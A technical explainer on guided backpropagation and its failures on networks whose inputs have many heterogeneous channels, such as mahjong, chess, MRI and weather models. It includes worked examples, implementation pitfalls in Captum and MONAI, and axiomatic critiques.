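# Guided backpropagation and its failures in models with many different input channels

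## What an attribution map is asked to show when the input has many channels

Guided backpropagation marks the parts of an input that could raise a neural network's score for a chosen answer. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity*, a paper on image classifiers. The method produces an attribution map, an array in which each number stands for the importance of the corresponding number in the input. When the input is a photograph, people display the map as a heatmap and look at which regions are highlighted.

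Many networks take inputs other than photographs, such as a game position encoded as hundreds of planes, several MRI scans of one brain, or the state of the atmosphere at many heights. People explain these networks with methods first devised for photographs. According to *SMILE* (2026), explanations of medical models that combine several kinds of data still come mostly from techniques applied after training, often the classic ones.

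### Input channels and feature maps

A convolutional network passes a grid of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer slides small filters over the grid. At every position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by learned weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. This is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is one filter at one position, and it is active when its sum is positive. The last layer of a classifier gives one score per class, called a logit, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities.

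In the literature, "channel" can mean either an input channel or a feature map. An input channel is one layer of the input stack, such as one MRI sequence. A feature map is the grid of activations that one filter produces inside the network. The two counts are unrelated. The chess network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) has 52 input channels and 160 feature maps, while the mahjong model *Mortal-S42* has 1,012 input channels and is 192 feature maps wide.

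In the usual design, a first-layer filter has a separate set of weights for each input channel but adds the results together, so every feature map keeps information about position but mixes all the input channels. Grad-CAM, a popular method that builds a coarse map of positions from late feature maps, therefore has no separate value for each input channel.

### What the stacks contain

The red, green and blue channels of a colour photograph share a unit and a range, and they record the same scene at the same instant. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which set the pattern for later work, merged the channels by keeping the largest of the three gradient magnitudes at each pixel. This loses little, because people rarely want to know which colour channel mattered.

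*Suphx* (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020) describes a program of the same name that plays Japanese mahjong. The game has no picture to start from, so each input channel is a row of 34 entries, one per kind of tile. Four channels hold the player's own tiles, and the entry for a kind of tile in the nth of them records whether the hand has n such tiles. A category, such as who deals, takes several channels, each all 0 or all 1. Scores and other whole numbers are divided into ranges, with one such channel per range. More than a hundred other channels hold the results of a search, such as whether discarding a given tile can lead to a 12,000-point hand after three replacements. These search channels partly repeat information in the hand channels. The model that chooses a discard has 34 logits, one per kind of tile.

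*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes the chess input of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Each of the last eight positions has 14 planes, 12 for the pieces (six types for each player) and two for repetitions. Seven more planes give the colour to move, the castling rights, the move count and the number of moves without progress. Each of these seven is a broadcast plane, which repeats one number on all 64 squares. Most planes are binary, but the two counts are real numbers.

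Published descriptions of closely related chess programs give different numbers of input channels. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) worked with models from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project modelled on AlphaZero, and described the input as 21 planes for each of eight positions. That makes 168 planes, compared with AlphaZero's 119. The difference would arise if the seven broadcast planes were repeated for every position. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) gives 112 planes for Leela, made up of 13 for each of eight boards plus eight full planes. Anyone who reads a map channel by channel needs the channel list from the code of the model being studied, because a paper about a related model may number the planes differently.

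In medical imaging, the input has few channels, but each is large. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, trained a network to grade brain tumours from four MRI sequences: T1, T1 with a contrast agent (T1C), T2 and FLAIR. All four show the same brain but carry different information. Radiologists usually describe anatomy from T1 and disease from T2.

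Weather models also mix physical units. *Data-driven medium-range weather prediction with a Resnet pretrained on climate simulations* (Rasp and Thuerey, 2020) uses 114 input channels, made up of geopotential, temperature, two wind components and humidity at seven heights, plus three single-level variables, all at three points in time. Land, terrain height and latitude are constant fields, apparently additional to the 114.

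| Model | Input channels | Positions per channel | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suphx, discard model | 838 | 34 | 28,492 |
| Mortal v4 | 1,012 | 34 | 34,408 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 119 | 8 × 8 | 7,616 |
| Leela models as in Hammersborg and Strümke | 168 | 8 × 8 | 10,752 |
| Brain tumour grading | 4 | 240 × 240 × 155 | 35,712,000 |
| Weather, without the constant fields | 114 | 32 × 64 | 233,472 |

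An entry here is the value of one channel at one position in the input. Channels are heterogeneous when they differ in meaning, unit, range or type, and the channels of every stack in the table differ in at least one of these ways.

### Which channel, as well as where

When an input has many channels, an attribution map should show which channels mattered as well as which locations. Jin and colleagues showed heatmaps to six neurosurgeons and asked how well the marked areas agreed with their clinical judgement. One surgeon reported spending 90% of their MRI reading time on the T1C channel. A surgeon gave 75 out of 100 to a map that marked the tumour well on the FLAIR channel, and deducted the other 25 points because the map should have prioritised T1C.

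Merging the channels is harmless for a photograph, but here it would remove the information about which channel mattered. If someone merged the 838 channels of Suphx in the way that Simonyan and colleagues merged three colours, 34 numbers would remain. A high value at the five of bamboo would not show whether a tile in the hand, an opponent's discard or a look-ahead channel caused it. In a broadcast plane, location has no meaning. The right to castle in chess, for example, does not belong to any square, but a map assigns it 64 separate numbers.

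An attribution map with a value for every variable at every position can be averaged over either one. Rasp and Thuerey averaged the size of their map's values over all variables to find the region that influences a forecast for London, and over all positions to find the influence of each variable. Comparing temperature with humidity by the second average makes sense only if their numbers are comparable. Rasp and Thuerey had mostly normalised the inputs beforehand, but still described the analysis as mainly qualitative.

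### The gradient map

The gradient map, the oldest of these maps and the starting point for guided backpropagation, consists of the derivative of the logit with respect to each input entry. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with a linear model. If the score is S(x) = w·x + b, the weight w of an entry measures how strongly that entry affects the score. Near a given input x₀, a linear function approximates a deep network, and that function's weights are the derivatives at x₀.

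One backward pass computes the derivative of the chosen logit with respect to every input entry. It starts at the logit with the value 1 and works back through the layers, multiplying by each weight. At a ReLU, the signal passes unchanged if the unit was active and stops if it was not. Each path from an entry to the logit that runs only through active units therefore contributes the product of its weights, and the derivative for that entry is the sum of these products.

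A network with two entries, a = 2 and b = 1, is small enough to follow by hand:

- h₁ = ReLU(2a − b) = 3
- h₂ = ReLU(a + b) = 3
- h₃ = ReLU(b − a) = 0
- logit = 3h₁ − h₂ + 4h₃ = 6

Unit h₃ is inactive, so it blocks the paths through it. The remaining paths give 3·2 − 1·1 = 5 for a and 3·(−1) − 1·1 = −4 for b. Raising a to 2.01 lifts the logit to 6.05, and raising b to 1.01 lowers it to 5.96.

The backward pass starts from a class's logit rather than its probability because the probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit for the same reason in a companion technique that constructs an image to suit a class, so that the result would stay focused on that class.

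### Three meanings of importance

The word "importance" has no rigorous definition in this field, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in their technical review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. A single prediction doesn't determine the scores either, because it can be divided among the input entries in infinitely many ways. In practice, people use "importance" to mean at least three things.

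**Sensitivity** is the rate at which the logit changes when an input value increases slightly. The gradient map shows this rate directly. In the small network, the sensitivities are 5 and −4.

An input entry's **contribution** is the share of the current logit that its current value accounts for. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses two investments to show how contribution differs from sensitivity. In the example, the capital after ten years is 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, with 100,000 dollars invested in x₁ and 1,000 in x₂. An extra dollar adds 10 dollars to the final capital if invested in x₂ but only 1.05 if invested in x₁, so x₂ has the higher sensitivity. But x₁ has the higher contribution, because it supplied 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars.

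Contributions are measured against a baseline, an input value that stands for "absent", and many methods require them to add up to the difference between the logit and its value at the baseline. With zero as the baseline, multiplying each derivative by its entry gives 10 for a and −4 for b in the small network, which add up to 6. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that this multiplication always gives an entry of zero a contribution of zero. If black is 0, a black ball on a white background stays dark in the map even when the ball decides the class. Most entries on a chess plane are zero, and an empty square can matter a great deal.

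The derivative with respect to an input can also differ from that input's contribution where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays level. On the level part the derivative is zero, although the input raised the value to 1.

**Reliance** is whether the answer would change if the information were gone. It is measured by the removal effect, the change in the logit when the baseline replaces an entry or a whole channel. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used an early form of this measure, covering parts of an image and observing the classifier's output. In the small network, which has three hidden units, setting a to zero activates h₃, and the logit falls from 6 to 3. The entry a therefore has a sensitivity of 5, a contribution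 of 10 and a removal effect of 3.

Redundant channels make it harder to tell which inputs a model relies on. Suppose the logit is 1 − ReLU(1 − u − v), and two channels that carry the same fact give u = v = 1. Both derivatives are zero, and removing either channel alone leaves the logit unchanged, but removing both lowers it from 1 to 0. A mahjong hand and the look-ahead channels computed from it can be redundant in this way.

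Removing part of the input can also produce an input unlike any in the training data. Wang and colleagues note that it is then hard to tell whether the score dropped because the information was missing or because the input was unlike the training data. Hammersborg and Strümke regard this as a serious obstacle in chess, where removing one piece usually changes the character of the whole position.

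The user's purpose determines which of the three they need. Rasp and Thuerey are unusually explicit that their gradient maps show which changes to the input would most affect the forecast, not which inputs were most important for it. That suited them because meteorologists already study how small disturbances grow. But a surgeon who asks whether a model used the T1C scan is asking about reliance, which a gradient map does not establish.

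### The search for cleaner maps

Gradient maps of photographs look speckled, with scattered bright pixels that match no visible object. Smilkov and colleagues list several possible causes. The network may really depend on those scattered pixels. The network's output may be flat in places, which would hide inputs that matter. Or the derivative may change sharply over tiny distances, since a ReLU network is made of linear pieces that meet at sharp corners. They offer some evidence for the last cause. When they moved an image by an amount too small to see, the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed significantly, though the classification stayed correct throughout. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether such noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method.

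Researchers have tried different remedies. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the derivatives along a path from a baseline to the input, so the result measures contribution rather than sensitivity. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass by discarding negative signals at every ReLU, and Springenberg and colleagues state that the result is no longer a true gradient.

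"Striving for Simplicity: The All Convolutional Net" introduced guided backpropagation to get sharper pictures of what a unit responds to, and judged the improvement by looking at the pictures. That check is weak for photographs and almost useless for inputs with many different channels. In a photograph of a dog, a viewer can see whether the bright pixels lie on the dog, but a row of 34 values from a look-ahead channel has no familiar shape to compare the attributions with.

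## Computing a guided backpropagation map

A guided backpropagation map takes one forward pass and one backward pass through a trained network, as a gradient map does. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the input through the network and record, for every ReLU, whether the number that entered it was positive.
2. Choose a logit and place the seed on it. The seed is the value that starts the backward pass, usually +1. All other logits get 0.
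3. Carry the signal back layer by layer. Convolutional and fully connected layers multiply it by their weights, exactly as for a true derivative. A max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small region of a feature map, sends the signal to the position that held this value.
4. At each ReLU, pass the signal on if the unit was active and the signal is positive. In all other cases, pass on zero.
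5. Stop at the input and read off one number for each entry.

Only step 4 differs from the computation of a gradient map.

### Three rules for the ReLU

Guided backpropagation combines the true gradient's rule with that of an older method, DeconvNet. In the formulas below, z is the ReLU's input in the forward pass, r is the signal that reaches the ReLU from the layer above in the backward pass, and s is the signal that continues to the layer below. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

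| Method | Rule at each ReLU |
|---|---|
| Gradient | s = r · 1[z > 0] |
| DeconvNet | s = r · 1[r > 0] |
| Guided backpropagation | s = r · 1[z > 0] · 1[r > 0] |

DeconvNet (short for "deconvolutional network") comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. Zeiler and Fergus wanted a picture of what had caused a unit to activate, so they reversed the network one layer at a time. They reasoned that a reconstructed feature map should have no negative values, because a ReLU never produces them, so they applied a ReLU to the backward signal. Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that DeconvNet differs from ordinary backpropagation only at the ReLU layers.

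The DeconvNet rule does not contain z, so information about the particular input enters the backward pass only at the max-pooling layers, through the "switches" that record where each maximum was. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) concludes from this that, in a network without pooling, DeconvNet shows average features rather than an explanation of the particular image.

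The guided rule applies both conditions. *Guided Backpropagation*, a page in the documentation of the explanation library Xplique, describes it as the ordinary derivative with one more filter.

### What the method was for

Most of *Striving for Simplicity* is about whether image classifiers need max-pooling. Springenberg and colleagues built networks that instead shrink the grid with convolutions that move two positions at a time. These networks have no switches, so DeconvNet fails on them. The guided rule appears near the end of the paper, where the team examined what a twelve-layer network had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

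Without switches, DeconvNet produced usable patterns for the first three layers but no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher ones. Springenberg and colleagues attributed this to the variety of images that can activate a high-level unit. No single pattern represents them all, so a useful picture has to be based on one actual image. The record of which ReLUs were active provides the information about that image. Ordinary backpropagation uses this record too, but the guided rule also removes negative signals, which come from units that lower the activation of the unit under study.

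The team replaced the long strides in the trained network with max-pooling, which gave DeconvNet its switches. DeconvNet failed completely without the switches, while guided backpropagation worked equally well either way. Because adding pooling after training might have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage, the team also tested a network that had used max-pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures.

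In 2018, *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* argued that guided backpropagation maps look clear because the method partially recovers the input image, regardless of the network's decision.

### A network with three input channels

A network with three input channels of one entry each is enough to show how the rules differ. The input is x = (1, 0, 2).

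- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ = 1, so h₁ = 1
- z₂ = 2x₁ − x₃ + 1 = 1, so h₂ = 1
- z₃ = x₂ − x₃ = −2, so h₃ = 0
- logit = h₁ − h₂ + 3h₃ = 0

With a seed of +1, the signals that reach the three ReLUs are the weights in the last line: 1, −1 and 3. Each method then applies its own rule and passes on s₁, s₂ and s₃. Below the ReLUs the methods agree again, because all of them multiply by the first-layer weights:

- entry for x₁ = s₁ + 2s₂
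- entry for x₂ = s₁ + s₃
- entry for x₃ = −s₂ − s₃

| Method | Signals after the ReLUs (s₁, s₂, s₃) | Map (x₁, x₂, x₃) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1, 0) | (−1, 1, 1) |
| DeconvNet | (1, 0, 3) | (1, 4, −3) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

The gradient rule blocks h₃, which is inactive. DeconvNet blocks h₂, whose signal is negative, but passes the signal for h₃, so the largest numbers in its map come from an inactive unit. Since the network has no pooling, DeconvNet gives (1, 4, −3) for every input.

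Guided backpropagation blocks both h₂ and h₃, so its map reflects only what passes through h₁. The entry for x₁ is +1, even though raising x₁ lowers the logit because x₁ also feeds h₂, with twice the weight. At x₁ = 1.1, the logit is −0.1. The entry for x₃ is 0, although the logit's derivative with respect to x₃ is 1 and setting x₃ to zero would lower the logit to −2.

A positive entry in a guided map guarantees that there is a path from that input entry to the output along which every unit is active and every derivative is positive, as Joshi and Guerzhoy (2023) describe in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*. This follows from the rule because no signal is negative after passing back through a ReLU. An entry can therefore be positive only if at least one positive weight connects it to a unit with a positive signal. The same argument applies to that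 unit and the layer above it, and so on up to the logit.

The guided rule does not keep every positive path, because it acts on the total signal at each unit. Suppose a unit receives +1 along one path and −3 along another. The sum is −2, so the rule replaces it with zero, and both paths disappear from the map.

Joshi and Guerzhoy used a variant of the method to see how a network determines which way up a photograph should be. They discard negative signals because they consider it more sensible to show evidence that a feature is present than evidence that one is absent, given that any image lacks far more features than it contains. One of their maps outlines a wine glass in an upside-down photograph that the network had classified as upright. They suggest that the network mistook the glass for a light fixture, though they call such readings speculative. Their reason for discarding negative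 signals is less convincing for a game, where a player may choose a move because something has not happened.

### Why the map can contain negative entries

A guided backpropagation map can contain negative values. The rule removes negative signals only at the ReLUs, and the backward pass ends with a multiplication by the first-layer weights, which can have either sign. An entry is negative when negative weights outweigh positive ones in its connections to the first-layer units that still carry a signal. Increasing the input at that position tends to reduce those units' activations.

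Setting the negative entries to zero is a separate choice, and *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) treats it as one. Its method, Rectified Gradient, passes a signal back through a ReLU only if the product of the unit's activation and the signal exceeds a threshold. At the input, the method multiplies the signal by the input values and sets negative results to zero. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so with a threshold of zero the product test is the same as the guided rule. Rectified Gradient then gives the guided map multiplied by the input, with negative entries set to zero. For the three-channel network, this is (1, 0, 0), where the second entry is zero because that channel's input value was zero.

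The discarded negative entries may look like clutter in a photograph, but when the input channels measure different things, a negative entry can be the useful one, for instance if it marks a channel whose lower values would support the answer. People who report using guided backpropagation may handle these entries differently, so they should state whether they removed them, took absolute values or multiplied by the input.

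### The choice of seed

The size of the seed does not matter much, because the ReLU rule depends only on the sign of a signal. A seed of 2 instead of 1 doubles every entry and leaves the pattern unchanged. But the sign of the seed determines which signals the rule sets to zero.

The original DeconvNet procedure starts the backward pass from the activation of the chosen unit instead of from 1. For a unit behind a ReLU, the activation is positive and only rescales the map. Copying the procedure can cause trouble when the unit is a logit, which can be zero or negative. In the three-channel network the logit is 0, so starting from it would return an empty map.

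We use a seed of −1 to find what would lower the logit. The signals that reach the ReLUs are now −1, 1 and −3. Only h₂ is both active and receiving a positive signal, so (s₁, s₂, s₃) = (0, 1, 0) and the map is (2, 0, −1). Raising x₁ increases h₂, which lowers the logit, and raising x₃ decreases h₂. This map requires its own backward pass, because multiplying the first map by −1 would give (−1, −1, 0) instead.

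The two maps separate effects that the gradient combines. Channel x₁ has an entry of 1 in the +1 map and 2 in the −1 map because it feeds one unit that supports the answer and another that opposes it. Its derivative is the difference, 1 − 2 = −1.

In this network, the difference between the maps is the gradient for every channel:

(1, 1, 0) − (2, 0, −1) = (−1, 1, 1)

For any number r, max(r, 0) − max(−r, 0) = r. Each active unit therefore passes its signal in exactly one of the two backward passes, and subtraction recovers the signal with its correct sign. No later step clips the signal, because there is only one layer of ReLUs between the logit and the input.

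A second hidden layer breaks this relation. Let x be the number of copies of a mahjong tile that the players have already discarded. There are four copies of each tile, and a network might compute how many remain:

- g = ReLU(x) = 1, for x = 1
- k = ReLU(4 − g) = 3
- logit = k = 3

One more discarded copy lowers the logit by 1, so the gradient is −1. With a seed of +1, the signal passes through k and reaches g as −1, and the guided rule sets it to zero there. With a seed of −1, the rule sets the signal to zero at k. Both guided maps and their difference are therefore 0 at the network's only input, even though the answer depends completely on it.

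The difference can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the first hidden layer has a second unit, g₂ = ReLU(x), the second layer has another unit, k₂ = ReLU(g₂), and the logit is 2k + k₂. The gradient is −2 + 1 = −1. In the +1 map, the path through g disappears as before and the path through g₂ remains, so the entry is 1. The −1 map is 0 because the rule removes both signals at the second layer. The difference is therefore +1, although the gradient is −1.

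In a network with two hidden layers, let a and b be the signals that reach an active unit in the lower layer from seeds of +1 and −1, after the upper layer has clipped each one. The gradient at that unit is a − b, but the difference between the two guided passes is max(a, 0) − max(b, 0). These are equal if neither a nor b is negative, and usually differ otherwise. Each further hidden layer adds another place where signals can be lost.

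### Both seeds in a mahjong program

Dwango Media Village's *Deep Learning Mahjong AI "NAGA"* (2019) describes a public use of guided backpropagation on a network with many different input channels. NAGA learned mahjong from the records of the highest-level table on Tenhou, a large Japanese online mahjong site, where it reached the rank of eighth dan. One of its four convolutional networks chooses which tile to discard. The input to this network covers the player's own hand, the discards of all four players, their calls (the tiles they have claimed from one another), the scores and the number of unseen tiles.

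NAGA's developers let visitors step through a recorded game and see the reasons for each discard. They compute one gradient to amplify the chosen discard, and present the inputs it highlights as those that led to the choice. They compute a second gradient to attenuate the discard, which highlights inputs that would lead NAGA away from it. This description fits seeds of +1 and −1, though they give no formula.

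The claim that the highlighted inputs "led to" the discard is stronger than the method supports. A positive entry guarantees a path of positive derivatives, and the three-channel network has such a path from x₁ even though raising x₁ lowers the logit. Dwango Media Village does not describe testing the maps, for example by changing the highlighted inputs and checking whether the discard changes.

The developers acknowledge that the maps show only individual inputs, whereas they believe the deeper layers work with combinations. Their example is a player who holds the 3, 5 and 7 of circles when nobody has yet discarded a 4 or a 6. The maps could also omit the fact that nobody has discarded those tiles, just as a count of discards had no entry in either map of the two-layer network above. Whether this happens in NAGA depends on its weights.

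At least one later mahjong project used methods other than guided backpropagation. In *Proposal of a Conversational Mahjong Review Support System Based on Contribution Visualization*, Takano, Miyamoto and Katagami built a discard model patterned after Suphx and explained it with Grad-CAM and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs. They then used ChatGPT to put the results into words.

### Implementation traps

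Most people compute these maps with a library, and a set-up error can go unnoticed because the result still looks like an attribution map. In PyTorch, a widely used neural network framework, a programmer can include a ReLU as a module, which is an object stored in the model, or call it as a function. The forward pass gives the same numbers either way. But if a library changes the backward pass with hooks, which are pieces of code attached to modules, it cannot modify a ReLU called as a function.

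Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch, attaches its hooks only to `torch.nn.ReLU` modules. The hook takes the ordinary derivative at the ReLU and replaces negative values with zero, which is equivalent to the guided rule. Captum's developers warn in the documentation that this does not work properly for ReLUs called as functions, but the program prints no warning. It prints a message about setting hooks on ReLU activations before looking for any, and it does not check whether it found one. If the three-channel network calls all its ReLUs as functions, Captum returns (−1, 1, 1), which is the gradient map. If a model uses modules in some layers and functions in others, the result is a mixture of guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient.

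The development version of MONAI, a medical imaging library, temporarily replaces ReLU modules with a version that applies both conditions of the guided rule. It finds these modules by searching for "relu" in their names, so it would miss a ReLU that the programmer named "act" or one that PyTorch numbered automatically within a sequence of layers. The search would also match "prelu", a common name for a parametric ReLU, which lets scaled negative values through. Replacing that module with a plain ReLU would also change the forward pass, so the map would be computed for a different model.

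Some programmers define a single ReLU module and use it at every layer. A user in the PyTorch forum thread *Guided backprop* asked whether this is a problem and how to tell. Captum's FAQ covers functional ReLUs and reused modules together, and lists guided backpropagation among the hook-based methods that can go wrong. The FAQ may be partly out of date, since it also lists DeepLift, and Captum's DeepLift code now contains rules for functional operations. Reusing a module seems harmless for guided backpropagation as long as the hook runs every time the signal passes through the module, because the clipping code stores nothing between calls.

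The two-layer mahjong network can show whether the hook in a particular installation catches both ReLUs. The correct result is 0 with a seed of either +1 or −1. With a seed of +1, a result of −1 means that the hook missed the lower ReLU. With a seed of −1, a result of 1 means that it missed the upper one. Captum has no argument for the seed, so the second test needs a small wrapper module that returns the negative of the logit.

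The map also depends on which output backpropagation starts from. Captum starts from the value the model returns, and the example in its documentation is a classifier that returns probabilities. If the chosen class has probability p and another class has probability q, backpropagating a seed of +1 through the softmax gives p(1 − p) at the chosen logit and −pq at the other. The ReLUs then receive a mixture of signals for and against several classes, and the guided rule sets the negative values in this mixture to zero. To explain a single logit, the user has to remove the softmax first.

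Many deep networks add the input of a block of layers to the block's output, and neither Captum nor MONAI has a special rule for these residual additions. In the backward pass, one copy of the signal runs through the block, another skips it, and the two are added at the block's input. If there is a ReLU there, the guided rule acts on their sum. For example, a skip signal of +1 and a block signal of −3 add up to −2, which the rule replaces with zero, while +3 and −1 add up to 2, which continues towards the input. If a chain of skip connections contains no ReLU, a negative signal can travel along it to the first layer unclipped, and the map is then part guided backpropagation and part ordinary gradient.

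The definition of guided backpropagation doesn't carry over directly to activation functions other than the ReLU. Joshi and Guerzhoy note that features can count as activated or depressed only because a ReLU's output is either positive or zero. A leaky ReLU lets a small fraction of a negative value through. GELU, a smooth alternative, has a negative slope over part of its range, so the derivative at a single unit can reverse the sign of a signal. Someone who wants a guided map for such a network has to decide what replaces the two conditions, and should report that decision. Captum leaves these activations with their ordinary derivatives.

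Transformers present several of these difficulties at once. Their attention layers combine information from different positions using weights that themselves depend on the input, and normally contain no ReLU. Residual additions carry the signal around each attention layer and each feed-forward layer. The guided rule could therefore act only in the feed-forward layers, and many transformers use GELU there. For a transformer without any ReLU modules, Captum's `GuidedBackprop` returns the gradient map.

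## What a positive entry does and does not establish

People usually take a positive entry in a guided backpropagation map to mean that raising that input would raise the logit, or even, as in NAGA's case, that the input led to the answer. The three-channel network from the previous section is small enough to check both readings. Its input is (1, 0, 2) and its logit is 0. Its active units are h₁, which supports the answer, and h₂, which opposes it.

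| Entry | Value | Guided map | Gradient | Fall in the logit when 0 replaces the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₃ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The usual reading fails for x₁, as the previous section showed. Removing x₁ does not change the logit, because it switches off both active units, whose effects had cancelled out. But a removal effect of zero does not show that the model ignores x₁, since halving x₁ would raise the logit to 0.5.

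The usual reading is correct for x₂, since raising it from 0 to 1 raises the logit from 0 to 1. But x₂ is already at its baseline value, so there is nothing to remove, and it is odd to say that x₂ led to the answer. On a chess plane, such an entry would correspond to an empty square where adding a piece would raise the logit.

The map leaves only x₃ blank, although removing x₃ has the largest effect. The unit h₂ lowers the logit, and x₃ raises the logit by suppressing h₂. Both weights on this path are negative, so their product is positive, but the backward pass applies them one at a time. The signal is −1 after the weight between the logit and h₂, and the guided rule sets it to zero before it reaches the weight between h₂ and x₃. The error for x₁ has the same cause, because the guided rule also removes its harmful effect through h₂ at this ReLU.

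### When the usual reading holds

If every weight above the first layer is non-negative, a seed of +1 produces no negative signal at any ReLU. The guided rule then removes only what the gradient rule removes, so the guided map equals the gradient map. The first-layer weights can have either sign, because the backward pass meets no ReLU below them. In the three-channel network, changing the weight of h₂ in the logit from −1 to +1 makes both maps equal to (3, 1, −1).

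Ordinary training does not keep weights non-negative. The learned scale that batch normalisation applies to each feature map also counts as a weight, and it can be negative too. For a single input, a weaker condition is enough, namely that no active unit receives a negative signal during that backward pass. The easiest check is to compare the guided backpropagation map with the gradient map, but the gradient map already shows the direction of the effect. Even where the two maps agree, they show that direction only for small changes to the input.

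### One function, several maps

The guided map also depends on how a network computes its answer. All three networks below return x whenever x lies between 0 and 1. The table gives their maps at x = 0.5.

| Network | Gradient | Guided map |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) | 1 | 2 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 0 |

The first two networks both compute ReLU(x), but at any positive x their guided values are 1 and 2. In the second, ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), the rule removes the signal for the subtracted unit and keeps the 2 from the other unit. The guided value can be made arbitrarily large. For example, ReLU(11x) − ReLU(10x) also computes ReLU(x) but has a guided value of 11. In 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the input raises the output only by lowering the subtracted unit. The rule again removes that unit's signal, so the input's entry is 0.

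*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* formalized this kind of concern as implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs have identical attributions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan reasoned that attribution assigns credit or blame for an output to the inputs, a definition that does not refer to the network's internal construction. They also argued that a network often has more parameters than its function needs, so two training runs can produce different weights but the same function, and a user would not want the explanations to differ. The gradient meets the requirement because the chain rule gives the same derivative whatever the intermediate steps.

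The paper faults other methods on this point, and criticises guided backpropagation for breaking a different axiom, sensitivity. Suppose an input and a baseline differ in one entry and the network's outputs for them differ. Sensitivity requires the attribution for that entry to be non-zero. The counterexample is the network

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).

With x₁ = 3, the output is 1 at x₂ = 1 and 2 at x₂ = 0. The guided entry for x₂ is still 0 at every input, because the backward signal that reaches ReLU(x₂) is never positive. Starting the backward pass from −1 does not help, because the outer ReLU removes the negative signal. The plain gradient also breaks the sensitivity axiom, but only where the function is flat, and at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 it correctly gives −1 for x₂.

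Guided backpropagation also breaks the converse axiom, that an input with no effect on the function must receive a score of zero. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls this axiom "dummy". The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always returns 0, yet its guided map is 1 for any positive x.

A method that breaks an axiom can still be useful. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they treat choosing a method as choosing which axioms to keep. Wang and colleagues add that satisfying the axioms does not guarantee a useful explanation. But because of the failures above, a user can't infer from a zero that an input has no effect, or from a positive number that it has one.

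### The evidence that clipping removes

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) points out that guided backpropagation can fail to highlight inputs that contribute negatively to the output. The paper presents a rival method, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and divides the difference in the output among the inputs.

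One of their examples is the function used earlier to illustrate redundant channels, 1 − ReLU(1 − u − v). The gradient is zero only where this function is flat, but guided backpropagation gives zero everywhere because the weight between the ReLU and the output is negative. For example, at u = v = 0.3, the gradient is (1, 1) and the guided map is (0, 0).

Another example is a network that computes the smaller of two numbers, min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). Shrikumar and colleagues used it to show that most backward methods give all the credit to one input, although both matter. The guided rule does worse on this network. The backward signal at the ReLU is −1, so the rule removes it and the map is (1, 0) for every input. If a and b are binary channels that must both be 1, such as two conditions for a legal move, then at a = 1 and b = 0 the output is 0 and only raising b would change it. The gradient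 there is (0, 1), but the guided map is still (1, 0), so it marks the condition that is already met instead of the missing one.

Shrikumar and colleagues also ran an experiment on simulated DNA, where they knew which parts of the input determined the answer. Each input had 200 positions and four channels, one for each of the letters A, C, G and T. They generated random background sequences and inserted short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. A quarter of the sequences had both patterns, a quarter had only the GATA1 pattern, a quarter had only the TAL1 pattern, and a quarter had neither. They trained a network with two convolutional layers to answer three yes-or-no questions: whether both patterns were present, whether the GATA1 pattern was present, and whether the TAL1 pattern was present.

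For each test sequence, the team found the five stretches that best matched each pattern and added up the importance that each method gave them. They multiplied the guided map by the difference between the input and a reference made of average letter frequencies, because this worked better than the plain map. The results for guided backpropagation were mixed:

- It gave positive importance to TAL1 patterns on the question about GATA1, where they should count for little.
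- On the question about both patterns, its scores were no higher in sequences that had both than in sequences that had one, so it missed the fact that the patterns work together.
- Its scores jumped once a match reached a certain strength and hardly rose after that, so a weak match could score too high. The gradient multiplied by the input did the same.
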